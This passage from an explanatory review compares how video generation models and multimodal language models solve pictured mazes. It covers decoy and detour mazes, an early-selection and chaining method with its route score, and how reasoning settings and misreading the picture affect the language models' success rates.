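Newman and colleagues designed some mazes in which the gift looks closer than it is. In the *decoy* mazes, the gift appears to be right beside the elf, but a lake square blocks the direct way, and the legal route around it takes four or five moves. In the *detour* mazes, the gift is two squares away, but a wall of lakes forces a route of 8 or 12 moves. The table gives the results for Wan2.2:

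| Maze | Legal route | Attempts that succeed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1–2 moves | 60% | gift moves, or elf takes a wrong path (33% of failures each) |
| Mostly lake, one corridor | 3–7 moves | 69% | elf enters the lake (50%) |
| Decoy | 4–5 moves | 6% | elf enters the lake (55%) |
| Detour, 4 by 4 | 8 moves | 29% | gift moves (80%) |
| Detour, 6 by 6 | 12 moves | 0% | gift moves (36%) |

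Most of these rows cover only two to four mazes, so the percentages are rough. The decoy result still stands out because the model can follow a corridor of similar length when the gift looks farther away. The model behaves like the agent on the small grid that always reduced its distance to the goal, except that the elf in a generated video can pass through the barrier.

The 12-move detour is harder to interpret because the video may end before the model can finish the route. On ordinary mazes, success fell below 10 percent once the route reached 13 moves, while the number of lakes made almost no difference. In many failed detours, the gift slid towards the elf, which completes the requested scene without the elf walking the route.

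Other benchmarks distinguish between kinds of illegal solution. In *MMGR* (2025), Wan2.2 altered the layout of at most 10 percent of the mazes but crossed walls in nearly all of them. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) includes videos in which the moving object appears in two places at once or heads for the wrong goal. Heading for the wrong goal may be a mistake in reading the picture, even if the route is sensible.

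Some failures may also come from drawing the route. He and colleagues wrote the solution into the prompt as explicitly as they could, so the models did not have to find it. This helped some models, but the gains were limited, and the videos often still failed to show the complete solution.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Because the route appears early, Newman and colleagues could reject bad attempts before finishing them. Their method starts many videos from different noise, stops after about five steps, scores the routes and completes only the best one or two. With 400 steps of computation, it can examine 73 starts and finish one, compared with ten videos if each were completed.

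The score for each route is

1 − *d*(end, gift) / *d*(start, gift) − 0.5λ,

where *d* counts rows plus columns and ignores lakes, and λ is the share of frames in which the elf is on a lake. In a detour maze, a complete legal route scores 1. A shortcut that spends a fifth of the frames on the lake scores 0.9. A legal walk that ends four squares from the gift scores −1, because the elf started only two squares away. The score therefore picks the legal route if one of the attempts completes it, but otherwise it can prefer the illegal shortcut.

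Newman and colleagues also chained videos together by using the last frame of a promising attempt as the starting image for the next video. The table shows how often at least one of two selected videos solved the maze. Chaining used up to three times as much computation as the other methods.

| Maze | Ten complete attempts | Early selection | Early selection and chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 86.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
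| 6 by 6 | 43.6% | 55.1% | 88.5% |
| 8 by 8 | 22.1% | 33.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 by 10 | 9.9% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Early selection does not change how the video model plans. The method found a solution in nearly every maze where at least one start led to a solution, except on the 6-by-6 mazes, where it missed some. It could not solve the 12-move detour because none of the attempts solved it. The system as a whole searches, but the researchers' program evaluates the routes, and that program has access to the lakes' locations.

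With chaining, the model makes a new plan for each stretch of a long route. On mazes with routes of 10 to 13 moves, this raised success from 16 percent with early selection alone to 67 percent. The method continues from the legal position closest to the gift and stops if no attempt makes progress. If it measures closeness in the same way as the score, it could fail on mazes where the elf first has to walk a long way away from the gift.

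### Language models that write out a search

Language models with image input can take a different approach to a maze, because they can write out and compare routes before they answer. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave several of them pictures of 100 mazes, mostly up to 13 by 13 squares, and asked for the exact moves of a shortest route or the answer that none exists. The models could not use tools. For some of them, a setting controls how much reasoning they write before the answer:

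| Mazes solved out of 100 | No added reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | not tested |

The scores without added reasoning are all weaker than they look. Of the 100 mazes, 28 have no route, so a program that always answered "no route" would score 28. Eight of the 15 mazes that GPT-5.5 solved without added reasoning had few or no walls.

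The Claude models' reasoning is visible in their output. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote down the maze row by row, began a route, noticed a wall and tried another way. It then counted the moves in several routes and chose an 11-move route over a 15-move one. This is a search by the definition in the first section. The model tried whole routes one after another in this example, although Rodríguez Salgado likens the method to breadth-first search.

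It is less certain that the GPT models find their routes in the same way. The evidence is that they improve greatly with more reasoning and do worse on long routes. The search they write out may not produce their answers either, as with the networks trained on A\* traces.

GPT-5.5 solved four of ten larger, 20-by-20 mazes. Three of those four had no route, and the other had a route of 37 moves. It reached the output limit of 8,192 tokens on two of the mazes it failed. On three more, it gave the correct length, but the grader rejected its path. The answer key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so some of the rejected paths may have been legal.

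Rodríguez Salgado also told two models not to convert the picture into a grid or search it step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out the grid anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this instruction and 19 with the usual one, a difference too small to show whether the model had changed its method.

### Misreading the maze or failing to plan

A model can search carefully and still fail if it has misread the picture of the maze. Claude Opus 4.6 read one 8-by-8 maze as 10 by 10 and then looked for a route on the wrong map. To separate reading errors from search errors, Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct grid as text. At the same low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 mazes instead of 2, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 instead of 31. Most of their failures with pictures therefore came from misreading the maze.

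Rodríguez Salgado draws the opposite conclusion about GPT-5.4. Without added reasoning, the model solved all eight mazes with few or no walls but only one of 15 with walls on a quarter of the squares. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures entirely to planning because the model could find the start and the goal. But nearly empty mazes hardly test whether a model can locate walls correctly.

With low reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 13 of the same 15 mazes, so it can extract the walls from the pictures when it can write out its reasoning. It may use some of that writing to read the picture and some to find the route. Giving GPT-5.4 the text grid without added reasoning would show how well it plans when it doesn't have to read a picture and can't write out a search.
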